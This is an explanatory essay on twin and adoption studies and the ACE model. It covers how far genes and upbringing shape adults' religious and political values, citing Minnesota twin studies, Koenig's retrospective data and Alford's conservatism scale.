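# How Much Parents Shape Their Children's Adult Values: Twin and Adoption Evidence, and What It Implies for Training AI

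## How twin and adoption studies separate genes from upbringing

Behavior genetics is the study of how much of the variation among people is associated with differences in their genes, and how much with differences in their surroundings. Researchers can rarely experiment on people, so they study families in which relatedness and upbringing vary by known amounts, including those with twins, adopted children, half-siblings and cousins. Over the past half century, they have applied these methods to almost everything measurable about people, from eyesight to divorce, including moral, political and religious values.

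Parents and their grown children often agree about religion and politics. Upbringing may explain this, as most people would assume, but parents who raise their own children also each pass on half of their genes, so the agreement alone cannot show whether genes or upbringing produced it. Eric Turkheimer's *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000) makes this argument about depression, but it applies equally well to churchgoing. If the children of depressed mothers grow up depressed, living with a depressed mother may have caused it, or the genes they inherited from her might have made them just as depressed in another household.

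To compare relatives, researchers first turn values into numbers using questionnaires. One much-used conservatism scale lists short phrases, such as "censorship", and respondents mark whether they favor each one by answering yes, no or unsure. Barlow (2019), in *Nature vs. nurture is nonsense*, mentions other items from a 1986 twin study, including nudist camps, pyjama parties and conventional clothes. Waller, Kojetin and colleagues (1990) list the religious items, which are Sabbath observance, divine law, church authority and Bible truth. Suppose that a conservative answer earns two points, an unsure answer one and a liberal answer none. Adding up the points over a few dozen items gives each person a total. The variance measures how widely these totals spread around their average, and its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the typical distance from the average. The correlation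 between pairs of twins is 1 if knowing one twin's total fixes the other's exactly, and 0 if twins are no more alike than strangers.

### The twin comparison

Researchers usually divide the variance in a trait using the ACE model, which splits it into three shares that add up to 1. Heritability (A) is the share that goes with genetic differences between people in a population. Shared environment (C) is the share due to whatever makes children raised in the same home alike, apart from genes, including their parents' teaching and the family's income, street and school. Nonshared environment (E) covers everything apart from genes that makes children of the same home differ. Different friends and teachers can contribute to E, but *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* also lists new mutations in the body's cells, other random biological processes and measurement error. For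 example, if someone answers "yes" to a survey question about censorship on Monday and "unsure" on Friday, the inconsistency adds to E.

All three numbers describe a population, so a heritability of 0.40 does not mean that 40 percent of any one person's conservatism came from her genes. That claim is meaningless for an individual.

Twins allow researchers to estimate the shares because nature supplies them in two kinds. Identical twins share all their genes; fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes on which people differ. Both kinds normally grow up in one home. If genes alone produced a trait, identical twins would correlate at 1 and fraternal twins at 0.5. If the shared home alone produced it, both would correlate at 1. For the mixed cases in between, write rMZ for the correlation between identical (monozygotic) twins and rDZ for the correlation between fraternal (dizygotic)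 twins:

rMZ = A + C

rDZ = ½A + C

Subtracting the lower line from the upper leaves half of A, so

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

and putting that back into the upper line gives

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

What is left over is whatever makes even identical twins from one home differ:

E = 1 − rMZ

In an invented example, identical twins correlate at 0.62 on a conservatism scale and fraternal twins at 0.42. Doubling the 0.20 gap gives A = 0.40. C is twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical one, or 0.84 − 0.62 = 0.22, and E is the remaining 0.38. The home's influence also shows in the fraternal correlation. If only genes made twins alike, it would be half the identical one, or 0.31. It is 0.11 higher, and doubling that excess gives C.

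The method needs only two correlations, but its estimate of C is rather fragile. C is twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical correlation, so an error of 0.05 in the fraternal correlation becomes an error of 0.10 in C, which is itself small. The derivation also assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that matter (the equal-environments assumption), that genes act much the same in every home, and that people do not have children with partners who resemble them.

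The formulas also assume that the effects of genes simply add up, which matters especially for any claim that the home has no effect. If some effects depend on combinations of genes, fraternal twins resemble each other less than the model expects, because they share about half of the relevant genes but only about a quarter of the pairs. The fraternal correlation then falls below half of the identical one, A comes out too high, and C comes out too low. C can even be negative, as Steven Byrnes points out in his essay *Heritability*. There is some evidence that this happens. *The genetics of neuroticism* cites a review of personality research that found a heritability of 47 percent in twin studies but only 22 percent in family and adoption studies, a gap the reviewers attributed to gene combinations of this kind. A twin study may therefore find no effect of the shared home even when there is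 one.

### What adoption adds

Most children get their genes and their upbringing from the same parents, but a child adopted at birth gets genes from one couple and is raised by another. If such a child grows up to share the adoptive parents' politics, the resemblance isn't due to inherited genes.

The cleanest comparison uses two unrelated children whom the same parents adopt and raise. The genetic term in the twin equations is zero for this pair, so their correlation equals C, the shared-home term. For identical twins who grow up in separate homes, the shared-home term is zero and the correlation equals A, the genetic term. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib in 2011 that these two facts are the best answer to the complaint that nobody knows what a heritability means. If C is 0.1 and you are one standard deviation above average on a trait, an unrelated child raised with you should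 be about 0.1 standard deviations above average.

Adoption studies measure the effect of the home more directly than twin studies do. Researchers can estimate C, the effect of the shared home, from a single correlation, without the subtraction and doubling that the twin formulas require. The estimate doesn't depend on how genes combine or how identical twins are treated. Adoption also addresses passive gene-environment correlation, which arises because parents supply both the genes and the home, and the two influence the child in the same direction. Devout parents, for example, may pass on a disposition to belief and also take the child to church. This correlation makes both identical and fraternal twins more alike, so the twin formulas attribute it entirely to C. Adoption removes it, provided that the agency placed the child without regard to the biological parents.

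Agencies do not always do that. In a later book that Byrnes quotes, Turkheimer notes that babies of the best-off biological mothers tend to go to the most affluent adoptive families, a practice known as selective placement. This can make adopted children resemble their new parents for genetic reasons, which would inflate C. Adopted babies have also spent nine months in the biological mother's womb, and some spend months more in her care. Turkheimer still thinks adoption findings are meaningful, because many different research designs point the same way, but he regards arguing over the exact values as a waste of time. That seems a fair rule for twin studies as well. It is worth arguing about whether C is 0.05 or 0.30, but mostly not about whether it is 0.12 or 0.15.

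### The general baseline

*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) gives the broadest estimates of the typical size of these shares, covering virtually every twin study published between 1958 and 2012. It includes 2,748 publications, 17,804 traits and 14,558,903 twin pairs, or about 2.2 million pairs after correcting for those counted more than once because they were measured on several traits. The average reported heritability was 0.49, and the average C was 0.17.

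The same meta-analysis also averaged the raw twin correlations, which came to 0.64 for identical and 0.34 for fraternal twins. Applying the formulas above to these averages gives a heritability of 0.60 and a C of 0.04, noticeably different from its other estimates. The paper attributes the gap to how researchers choose their models. Twin correlations cannot yield estimates of both C and gene-combination effects at once, so researchers choose one based on their data. When the fraternal correlation is more than half the identical one, they fit a model with C. When it is less, they fit a model without C, and the meta-analysis has to record C as zero. For example, suppose one study's correlations imply a C of 0.10 and another's, because of gene combinations or chance, imply −0.10. The average should be zero, but it is recorded as 0.05 because the negative figure is entered as zero. For human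 traits in general, then, 0.17 is probably too high an estimate of C as the twin formulas define it.

Values show a different pattern. The meta-analysis sorts traits into 28 domains, and the last row below shows the one labeled Social Values. The A, C and E columns give the results of applying the twin formulas to each pair of correlations.

| | rMZ | rDZ | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented conservatism scale | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
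| All traits, 1958–2012 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Social Values, 1958–2012 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

Fraternal twins are almost as alike in their values as identical twins are, which is a sign that sharing a home influences values. Studies of values reported an average shared-environment estimate (C) of 0.27, among the larger figures for any domain, and their heritability estimates were among the lowest. Polderman and colleagues also list religion and spirituality, education, and conduct disorders as traits whose twin correlations are consistent with a substantial contribution from the shared environment.

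The fraternal correlation for Social Values is an average over only 45 traits, and its margin of error is about twice that of the identical-twin correlation, so the 0.16 and the 0.33 could each be off by more than 0.10. A more serious problem is that the average pools people of all ages, from teenagers living with their parents to adults who left home long ago. Across all traits, twins resemble each other less after adolescence, and the estimates of both A and C fall. Only studies of adults can show how much of the home's influence lasts.

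The meta-analysis also reports that 69 percent of studies are consistent with a model in which genes alone make twins alike, both overall and in the Social Values domain. This is compatible with the large C implied by that domain's average correlations. *The Heritability of Everything* (Turkheimer, 2015) explains that a study counts as consistent with the genes-only model if its data cannot rule the model out, and small studies can rule out very little. In its example, a study of 20 pairs with correlations of 0.7 and 0.2 would count as consistent, although 0.2 is well below half of 0.7.

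He was also unimpressed by the headline number. He considered it old news that about half of the variation in everything goes with genes, and he did not think much could be read into the departures from one half, such as around 0.7 for eye conditions and around 0.3 for attitudes. Some of those departures reflect how well researchers can measure the trait. The headline number may also be a little high in places. *Mapping the heritability of disease* (2026), a Danish check on disease traits, reports an average twin heritability of 0.445, compared with 0.593 in the 2015 database, although the two broadly agree on which conditions are more heritable.

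Turkheimer's 2000 article condensed the field's results into three laws of behavior genetics: all human behavioral traits are heritable, growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes do, and neither genes nor families account for a substantial part of the variation in complex behavior. In terms of the ACE model, A is always above zero, C is smaller than A, and E is large. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* recounts that Loehlin and Nichols had already remarked in 1976 on the "curious uniformity" of the gap between identical and fraternal twins across traits. Turkheimer has since said that he thinks of the laws as null hypotheses, meaning what a researcher should expect of a new trait before looking at it. Values are a good test of the second law, since C for Social Values is larger than A in the 2015 averages.

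### Shares of variance and sizes of effects

A C of 0.10 sounds like next to nothing, and writers on both sides of the argument about parents often treat it that way. But C is a share of variance, and variance is a squared quantity. To get back to the effect itself one has to take the square root. Measure a person's score in standard deviations from the average, and the ACE model amounts to

score = √A · a + √C · c + √E · e

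where a, c and e stand for the person's genes, home and everything else, each in its own standard deviations. With C at 0.10, a home one standard deviation above average shifts the child by √0.10, or about 0.32 standard deviations. That would take a child who would otherwise stand exactly in the middle of the population to about the 62nd percentile, and a home two standard deviations above average would take the same child to about the 74th. It is a modest effect, and most parents would be glad to have it.

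Del Giudice (2021), in *Are we comparing apples or squared apples?*, argues that shares of variance also exaggerate the differences between effects. If A is 0.40 and C is 0.10, genes seem four times as important as the home. But a one-standard-deviation change in genes shifts the score by 0.63 standard deviations, and the same change in the home shifts it by 0.32, so the effect of genes is only twice as large. Shares of variance can make a genetic effect look too small as well. *We should measure effect sizes on substantively important scales*, an essay arguing against Turkheimer, describes a DNA-based score that explains only 4 percent of the variance in university attendance but corresponds to the difference between a 20 percent and a 50 percent chance of going.

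The 0.32 is consistent with Caplan's example, in which you are one standard deviation above average and an unrelated child who grew up with you is only 0.1 above. Your score only weakly predicts your home, so your home is on average just 0.32 standard deviations above average. The other child's score rises by 0.32 of that, and 0.32 times 0.32 is about 0.10. Adopted siblings can therefore be barely alike even though their home affects each of them.

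For parents and children, the comparison favors the home a little more, a point Byrnes passes on in his essay. Genetic influence acts through two steps, from the parent's genes to the parent's trait and from the same genes to the child's. With A at 0.40, the child of a parent one standard deviation above average is therefore expected to be half of A, or 0.20 standard deviations, above average because of shared genes. The home's influence acts through only one step, so with C at 0.10 it could add as much as 0.32, the square root of C, if the parent's own standing on the trait were the only thing about the home that mattered. Other things about the home always matter at least a little, so 0.32 is a ceiling on how closely adopted children can resemble an adoptive parent.

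The c in the formula is defined by its results, so a home one standard deviation above average in this sense has more of whatever makes its children alike on the trait. The model does not show what that is or whether any parent knows how to provide it.

### Why a small C is compatible with a powerful home

Suppose a father reads the Bible aloud every evening, and the readings lead one son to become a minister and the other a militant atheist. Because the readings made the brothers differ, the model counts their effect under nonshared environment (E), and shared environment (C) does not rise. Barlow distinguishes the objective environment, which is what happened in the house, from the effective environment, which depends on whether it made the children more alike or less. Turkheimer concluded in 2000 that a small C does not mean families have no causal importance, only that what they do has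 no uniform result.

Researchers have looked for systematic effects of the things parents do differently with each child, and have found little. Turkheimer cites a review of 43 studies that measured differences between siblings' environments and related them to how the siblings turned out. The median share of variance that these measured differences explained was under 2 percent, while E as a whole accounted for around half. He concluded that E consists mostly of the unsystematic effects of all sorts of events. On this account, parents can influence their children greatly without passing on their values, as when a father's evening readings lead one son into the church and the other out of it.

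Genetic effects call for the same caution. Turkheimer borrows an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who imagined a society that starves and bullies red-haired children and keeps them out of good schools. Those children would do badly on intelligence tests, so the genes for red hair would look like genes for low intelligence. A twin study would attribute the whole effect to A, the genetic component, even though it comes from how people treat red-haired children and would disappear if that treatment changed.

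The other limit on C is that it measures only the effects of differences between the homes in a study, so it leaves out the effects of anything every home does. Nearly every home teaches its children to talk, so that teaching adds next to nothing to C, even though children would be helpless without it. Turkheimer's genetic example is that having two arms has a heritability of zero. Genes build the arms, but they build two for nearly everybody, and the few exceptions are mostly caused by accidents. If every household in a country taught that stealing is wrong, C for attitudes to theft could be zero even if that teaching were the reason most adults there do not steal.

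An estimate of C from one population therefore provides no evidence about kinds of homes not found in that population. A third of the twin studies in the 2015 meta-analysis used American samples, while Africa contributed 0.2 percent and South America 0.5 percent. Byrnes adds that twin and adoption research provides no evidence about new styles of upbringing, or about skills so rare that hardly any parent has them.

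Adoption studies cover an even narrower range of homes, because agencies turn away applicants who are poor, unwell or in unstable marriages. Critics often use this to discount a low C among adoptees. *An examination of early socioeconomic status and neighborhood disadvantage as independent predictors* cites an estimate that adoptive parents vary about 18 percent less than other parents in socioeconomic status, and only 7 to 8 percent less in antisocial behavior. Cutting the variance of homes by 18 percent would lower a true C of 0.10 to roughly 0.08, so screening for income, at least, could not make a large effect look small. Nobody has a comparable figure for parents' values, and households that would never apply to adopt, or would never be accepted, are missing entirely.

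A home's effect is easier to see when children move between very different homes. A Swedish study of registers covering three generations, *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations* (2026), compared people adopted into better circumstances with their biological siblings who were not adopted. The adopted siblings had fewer criminal convictions, more education and higher intelligence scores, and their children tended to do better than their cousins. Part of the gap could predate the adoption, because agencies may have chosen which sibling to place and biological parents may have had reasons for giving up one child and keeping another. Homes are also fairly easy to rank by quality when the outcomes are conduct and ability, but they can't be ranked that way by the values they teach. For religion, the question is more often whether a child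 raised in one faith, or in none, keeps to it.

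## Religious belief in twins raised apart and together

Many parents take their children to services, teach them to pray and enroll them in religious classes, so if the home has a lasting effect on any value, it should have one on religion. Psychologists long assumed it did, and some behavior geneticists agreed. Robert Plomin, a leading behavior geneticist, once wrote that religiosity showed no genetic influence. In *Intrinsic and extrinsic religiousness* (1999), Bouchard, McGue and colleagues objected that his evidence came from young people still living at home. Their own group at the University of Minnesota studied adults, including some of the rare twins raised in different families.

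### Twins who grew up in different homes

The Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart began in 1979. *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990) reports that more than 100 sets of twins or triplets separated in infancy had completed its week of psychological and physiological tests. For the study's 1990 paper on religion, *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religious Interests, Attitudes, and Values*, Waller and colleagues gave five questionnaire scales to 53 identical and 31 fraternal pairs raised apart. One scale came from a general inventory of values, one measured fundamentalist belief, and three measured interest in religious activities as an occupation or a pastime. For comparison, 458 identical and 363 fraternal pairs raised together completed two of the interest scales.

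Because identical twins raised apart share their genes but not a home, their correlation gives the heritability directly, including any effects of gene combinations. Fraternal twins raised apart should correlate half as strongly if the effects of genes add up. C, the shared-environment component, is the correlation for identical twins raised together minus the correlation for those raised apart.

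Waller and colleagues fitted a model to all the groups and estimated that genes accounted for about 50 percent of the variance on each of the five scales. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.50 for identical twins raised apart and 0.25 for fraternal twins raised apart. The study's other 1990 paper found that identical twins raised apart were about as similar in their social attitudes as identical twins raised together, which would put C close to zero.

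Some of the correlations for fraternal twins were near zero, and the researchers suspected that religiousness depends on particular combinations of genes, which fraternal twins seldom share. They tested this in the 1999 paper by giving two new scales to 35 identical and 37 fraternal pairs raised apart. The intrinsic scale measures religion as an end in itself, with items about private prayer and about basing one's whole approach to life on religion. The extrinsic scale measures religion as a means to something else, such as finding comfort or making friends at a place of worship.

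On the intrinsic scale, identical twins correlated at 0.37 and fraternal twins at 0.20. The fraternal correlation is about half the identical one, as expected if the effects of genes simply add up, so these results did not support the suspicion about gene combinations. The fitted heritability was 0.43. On the extrinsic scale, fraternal twins were more alike than identical twins, at 0.38 against 0.24, which no genetic model predicts. The fitted heritability was still 0.39, a compromise between the 0.24 implied by the identical pairs and the 0.76 implied by doubling the fraternal correlation. Bouchard and colleagues called the genetic findings for this scale tentative at best.

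### Objections to the separated twins

The samples are small. With 53 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.50 runs from about 0.27 to 0.68. With 31 pairs, the interval around 0.25 runs from about −0.11 to 0.56, so fraternal correlations near zero may be due to chance. In the 1999 study, the interval for the heritability of intrinsic religiousness was 0.15 to 0.64.

Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart*, makes a more basic criticism, though about IQ. He argues that identical twins raised apart provide evidence of genetic influence only if they are clearly more alike than fraternal twins raised apart, because separated twins also share a birth date, usually a country, and the religious revivals and declines they lived through. The study's 1990 paper left out the fraternal IQ correlations, and when nearly complete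 figures appeared later, the correlations for the two kinds of twins did not differ significantly.

For religion, the Minnesota researchers did publish fraternal correlations, but these data would fail Joseph's test too, because with so few pairs the gap between 0.37 and 0.20 could easily be due to chance. The researchers instead compared a model that included genetic effects with one that left them out, and the genetic model fit significantly better. But the model without genes predicts that separated twins are no more alike than strangers, so rejecting it shows only that the twins resemble each other, possibly for reasons other than genes.

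Joseph's test, however, is hard to pass without far more twins than the Minnesota study had. If the true correlations were 0.50 and 0.25, a study would need about 185 pairs of each kind to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The Minnesota study's failure to find one is therefore weak evidence against a genetic influence. The researchers did correct every score for age and sex, the most obvious things that twins share.

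Another objection is that the separated twins had some contact, which might have made them alike. The identical pairs in the 1999 study had spent an average of 151 days together before their separation and had been in contact for about 68 weeks in total, against an average of nearly 35 years apart. If the objection were right, pairs with more contact should have had more similar scores. The researchers found no significant link between contact and similarity among the identical twins on either scale. Among the fraternal twins they found one on the extrinsic scale, due entirely to time together before the separation. They attributed it to chance because the identical twins did not show it, but allowed that contact might affect this kind of religiousness. Their contact figures were also rough, because many twins filled in the scales by mail some time after the interviews.

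Adoption agencies may also have placed both twins in similar homes. To check, the researchers asked the twins how much their families had emphasized morality and religion while they were growing up. The answers of identical twins correlated at 0.32, which suggests that their homes were somewhat alike. But among participants raised by unrelated people, the family's emphasis correlated at only 0.10 with the person's own intrinsic religiousness as an adult. Similar homes can make separated twins alike only if the homes also influence them, so the expected resemblance is

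0.32 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.003

compared with an observed correlation of 0.37. Even if the family's emphasis had completely determined how religious the twins became, similar placement would have produced a correlation of only 0.32. This is a good answer, although it covers only one feature of the homes and relies on the twins' own descriptions of them. The 0.10 is also interesting in itself. Among participants who grew up with biological relatives the same correlation was 0.53, and most people would have taken that as evidence of a religious upbringing at work.

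The twins were also volunteers, and identical twins who discover how much they have in common may be more eager to take part. That would inflate their correlation, and the tests of contact and placement can't detect it. The best evidence on this problem comes from other designs. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religiousness* (Koenig, McGue and colleagues, 2005) cites a heritability of 0.41 for a fundamentalism scale in a sample of adult twins and adoptees, and reports that studies of adult twins generally find between 0.35 and 0.55. There are too few separated twins to settle the question alone, but their results are in the same range.

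### The same men as children and at 33

Koenig and colleagues wanted to know why studies of younger twins had found so little genetic influence on religiousness. Among Finnish twins aged about 16, for example, the heritability of religious fundamentalism was 0.11 for girls and 0.22 for boys. The researchers used Minnesota birth records to find male twins born between 1961 and 1964, and analyzed 169 identical and 104 fraternal pairs with an average age of 33. Each man answered nine questions, such as how often he attended services, prayed, read scripture and discussed religious teachings with his family. He answered them once for the present and once for when he was growing up. The highest possible score was 30.

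| | Growing up (recalled) | At about 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twin correlation | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Fraternal twin correlation | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| A (95% interval) | 0.12 (0.00–0.40) | 0.44 (0.12–0.66) |
| C (95% interval) | 0.56 (0.29–0.71) | 0.18 (0.01–0.47) |
| E (95% interval) | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) | 0.38 (0.30–0.47) |
| Standard deviation of scores | 5.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Shift from a home one standard deviation above average | 4.3 points | 3.1 points |
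| Shift from genes one standard deviation above average | 2.0 points | 4.8 points |

Identical twins stayed nearly as alike as they had been, while fraternal twins became less alike. As a result, the share of the variance due to the home fell from 0.56 to 0.18, and the genetic share rose from 0.12 to 0.44. The intervals are wide and overlap, but a model that held both shares constant fit the data significantly worse.

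The last two rows convert the shares back into points, using the square roots from the previous section, and on that scale the home's effect shrinks much less. A home one standard deviation above average added 4.3 points to a man's score in childhood and 3.1 at age 33. The share fell further because the men's scores had spread out, mainly through the effects of genes and of experiences the twins did not have in common. The home influences that mattered in childhood were also largely the ones that mattered in adulthood, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two.

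Koenig and colleagues explain the change by noting that a child has little say in whether the family goes to church, but a grown man can stop going. To test this, they split the nine questions into outward practices, such as attending services and observing holidays, and more private matters, such as prayer and the importance of faith. For outward practices, C fell from 0.53 to 0.18. For private matters, it fell only from 0.44 to 0.24, and the researchers could not rule out that it had stayed the same.

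The adult C may still be too high, because religious people tend to marry each other. When parents resemble each other genetically, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the twin formulas count the extra resemblance as an effect of the home. Waller and colleagues had found correlations of around 0.56 between spouses on several religious measures. If the parents of Koenig's twins were that similar and had chosen each other for their religiousness, the adult correlations would imply an A of about 0.60 and a C of 0.02. With the lower spouse correlation of 0.32 that the 1999 study found for intrinsic religiousness, C would be about 0.15. Koenig and colleagues acknowledge the bias but note that it cannot explain the fall in C from childhood to adulthood, since the parents were the same people throughout. Even with a spouse correlation of 0.56, the childhood C would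 still be about 0.4.

### How far to trust the memories

The childhood scores rely on the twins' memories from about two decades earlier. As a check, the researchers had each twin answer the same questions about his brother. The twins' ratings of their own childhood religiousness correlated at 0.68 with their brothers' ratings of them, compared with 0.83 for current religiousness. The brothers also agreed fairly well about how religious their parents were in those years, with correlations of 0.78 for fathers and 0.49 for mothers.

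Such agreement is only partly reassuring, since brothers may share a mistaken family story. A man who remembers a devout household may assume that he was devout himself, and his brother may do the same. They would then give similar answers whether they were identical or fraternal, which would inflate the childhood C. The men did describe themselves as more like their parents in childhood, with correlations of about 0.75, than at present, with correlations of about 0.35.

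People may also misremember the past to match their current beliefs. Australian data on twins and their parents show that children's own religion biases their reports of their parents' religion. But the adoptees in the 1999 study did not seem to do this much, because their memories of a religious home were almost unrelated to how religious they had become. Koenig and colleagues cite this result to defend their method, but they also call for studies that follow twins over time. Researchers who questioned the same twins in adolescence and again in early adulthood have since found that heritability does rise, and by more for attendance than for religious values. The increase therefore seems real, even if memory errors exaggerated its size.

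### Beyond Minnesota

The balance between genes and home differs from place to place. Koenig and colleagues cite a study of Australian men that found no genetic influence on church attendance, and another that found a larger effect of the shared environment on attendance in Australia than in the United States. Among 2,237 Danish twins, both identical and fraternal pairs were highly alike on most religious questions, which indicates a large effect of the shared environment. Genes mattered more for private religion, such as prayer and finding comfort in faith, than for going to church.

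International surveys cover many more countries than twin registries do, but they cannot separate genes from upbringing. *Cultural transmission and religious belief*, a 2024 analysis of data from the International Social Survey Programme, related people's religiosity to whether their parents had visibly practiced their faith. Having a practicing mother was associated with a religiosity score 0.44 points higher (about 0.29 standard deviations), and having a practicing father with a score 0.55 points higher (about 0.36 standard deviations). Because parents also pass on genes, the effect of their example alone is probably smaller.

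The same analysis found that about a fifth of the variation in religiosity lay between countries or regions rather than within them. A twin study in one country leaves all of that variation out of C, along with the effects of anything else that every home in the sample shares.

### Which religion, and how religious

All of these scales measure how religious a person is, not which religion the person belongs to. Two brothers can both be Lutheran even if one attends church every week and the other almost never goes. For their 1999 scale, the Minnesota researchers reworded items to cover synagogues and temples as well as churches, so that an equally devout Catholic and Jew would get the same score.

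Religious affiliation comes mostly from the family. In the Virginia 30,000, an American sample of twins and their relatives, people acquired their affiliation mainly through culture, while genes had a moderate influence on their religious attitudes and practices. Among 3,810 pairs of Australian twins and their parents, mothers had a significantly greater environmental influence on affiliation than fathers. The twins also shared a substantial environmental influence that did not depend on their parents' affiliation, so C, the shared environment, includes more than the parents' influence. Schools, friends and the twins' influence on each other are plausible sources. Nongenetic effects were also much larger among twins who still lived together.

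Part of the reason for the contrast is that children have to learn a denomination from someone, almost always their family. Identical twins adopted by a Catholic and a Methodist family would probably end up in different denominations despite sharing their genes. But how much they pray, how moved they are by a service and how readily they accept authority may depend partly on temperament, which can affect these things in either church.

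A religious affiliation is also easier to keep than a habit of attending services. Attending takes a decision every week, so a slight disinclination, repeated over years, will lower a person's religiousness score. It may not change the denomination they report, since a man who has stopped attending can still call himself a Lutheran. Small genetic differences can therefore change religiousness scores long before they change anyone's affiliation.

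This also suggests that genes might begin to matter for affiliation when people who lose interest give up the label too, as surveys of those who leave their parents' religion suggest many now do. Having a label at all then becomes partly a measure of devoutness. The Australian data may hint at this. Genes had a moderate effect on affiliation among women who no longer lived with their twin, but there was no such effect among women who still did, or among men.

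## Political attitudes before and after leaving home

The Minnesota researchers had to ask grown men to remember how religious they had been as boys. Political scientists have better data, because some twins answered political questions while they were growing up. In *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009) combined surveys of the same twins, taken every two years between the ages of 8 and 18, with a single survey of adult twins.

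Between the ages of 9 and 17, identical twins were no more alike in their political attitudes than fraternal twins. The estimate of genetic influence (A) is therefore zero, and the estimate of shared environment (C) equals the twin correlation. C grew markedly over those years, meaning that twins of both kinds came to agree more. But among twins in their early twenties who had left their parents' home, identical pairs were more alike than fraternal pairs. Hatemi and colleagues describe the genetic influence this implies as sizeable, and it remained stable throughout adult life.

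To see how the estimates can move so far, suppose both kinds of twins correlate at 0.60 at age 17, an invented figure that gives an A of 0 and a C of 0.60. In a large American sample of adults, identical twins correlated at 0.65 on a conservatism scale and fraternal twins at 0.43, which gives an A of 0.43 and a C of 0.22. On these figures, the correlation between identical twins hardly changes after 17, and C falls because fraternal twins become less alike. The Minnesota twins followed the same pattern on religiousness.

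*On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation*, a German study, offers an explanation for why fraternal twins become less alike after leaving home. Teenagers live with the same parents, income and expectations as their siblings, whatever their own dispositions. Young adults can choose surroundings that suit them, which researchers call active gene-environment correlation. One fraternal twin may enjoy novelty and move to a large city while the other takes a job near home, and after a few years among different friends they may vote differently. Identical twins are more likely to make the same move independently. The ACE model attributes the resulting difference between fraternal and identical twins to genes, even though the twins' new friends influenced their views.

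The large C at 17 reflected real agreement between teenagers and their families. But a 14-year-old asked about capitalism has probably heard little about it outside the home, and can repeat the household's view without much conviction. *Age-related changes in heritability of behavioral phenotypes over adolescence and young adulthood*, a meta-analysis, explains that lasting effects of experience would accumulate and lower heritability with age, while effects that faded would change it little. The stable adult heritability in the 2009 study fits fading effects better, although a growing influence of genes could also offset lasting ones.

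### Age or generation

The evidence is weakest where the change occurs, because the teenagers and the adults came from different surveys and the change appears at the switch between them. The researchers also did not decide who left home. Young people who move out early may differ in education or temperament from those who stay, and these differences may also affect their politics.

The adults all answered at about the same time, which creates a related problem. A 25-year-old and a 70-year-old in one survey differ in generation as well as age, and their generations learned about politics from different parents under different governments. If heritability rises with age in every generation but started lower in the older ones, the two trends could cancel out, and the survey would show the same heritability at every age even though it rose within each generation.

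Researchers can separate age from generation only by following the same people. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* reports on twins questioned in adolescence and again as young adults, whose attitudes changed more over time than those of an adult sample. This supports the view that early adulthood is a time of change, but it doesn't show that genes cause the change. Genetic differences also may not grow with age for every political attitude. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, a German study of three age cohorts, found no significant increase.

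### Ideology and party in adulthood

The conservatism correlations of 0.65 and 0.43 come from *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (Alford, Funk and Hibbing, 2005), which brought twin research to the attention of political scientists. It used the Virginia 30,000, the sample that also provided evidence on religious affiliation. Twins responded to 28 short phrases from the conservatism scale, and total scores could range from −28, if every answer was liberal, to +28. The median was between 2 and 3.

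The table gives a selection of their results. The published shares can differ by 0.01 or so from what the rounded correlations imply.

| | rMZ | rDZ | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatism, all 28 items | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Average single item | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Abortion | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Property tax | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
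| Opinion of the two main parties | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Party affiliation | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Willingness to give an opinion | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on all 28 items. E is much lower on the full scale than on a single item, because one careless answer matters less among 28. On 12 items with close equivalents in an Australian study, average heritability was 0.32 in the American data and 0.31 in the Australian data. Some items did differ, including attitudes to socialism and immigration, where the home had more influence in Australia. The immigration results may not be comparable, because the Australian question asked specifically about nonwhite immigration.

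How much the home shaped adult political attitudes depended on the issue. The shared-environment estimate (C) exceeded the genetic estimate (A) on only four items: abortion, gay rights, unmarried couples living together, and "liberals". Three of these concern sex and family life, which churches and parents tend to have firm views about. The home had little lasting effect on views about property tax or the military draft. Growing up in a home one standard deviation above average in opposition to abortion shifts an adult's view by about 0.62 standard deviations (the square root of the C estimate of 0.39), compared with 0.24 for property tax.

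Party affiliation has a heritability of 0.14, lower than any of the 28 items on the questionnaire, and a C of 0.41, higher than any of them. Alford and colleagues had expected this, since children of Democrats may pick up the party much as children of Methodists pick up the church. But the same twins' answers about whether they approved of Republicans and Democrats had about the same heritability and C as the average issue. People seem to take the party label from their family but judge the parties more by their own dispositions.

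The researchers also use party affiliation to defend the twin method. They ask why a flaw that makes traits look heritable when they are not would fail to do the same for party affiliation. This is a good reply to critics who think identical twins imitate each other in everything. It is weaker against a flaw that affects opinions more than party labels, such as identical twins discussing current issues more often than fraternal twins do.

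Older research on parents and children fits the same contrast. In the 1960s, Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi found that children's agreement with their parents on issues did not depend on how close the family was, how often it discussed politics or how much the parents cared about the subject. The result perplexed them, and it is hard to explain if parents pass on their opinions by teaching them. Genes would produce agreement whether or not a family discussed politics. Agreement about party depended more on family circumstances, as one would expect of something children learn at home.

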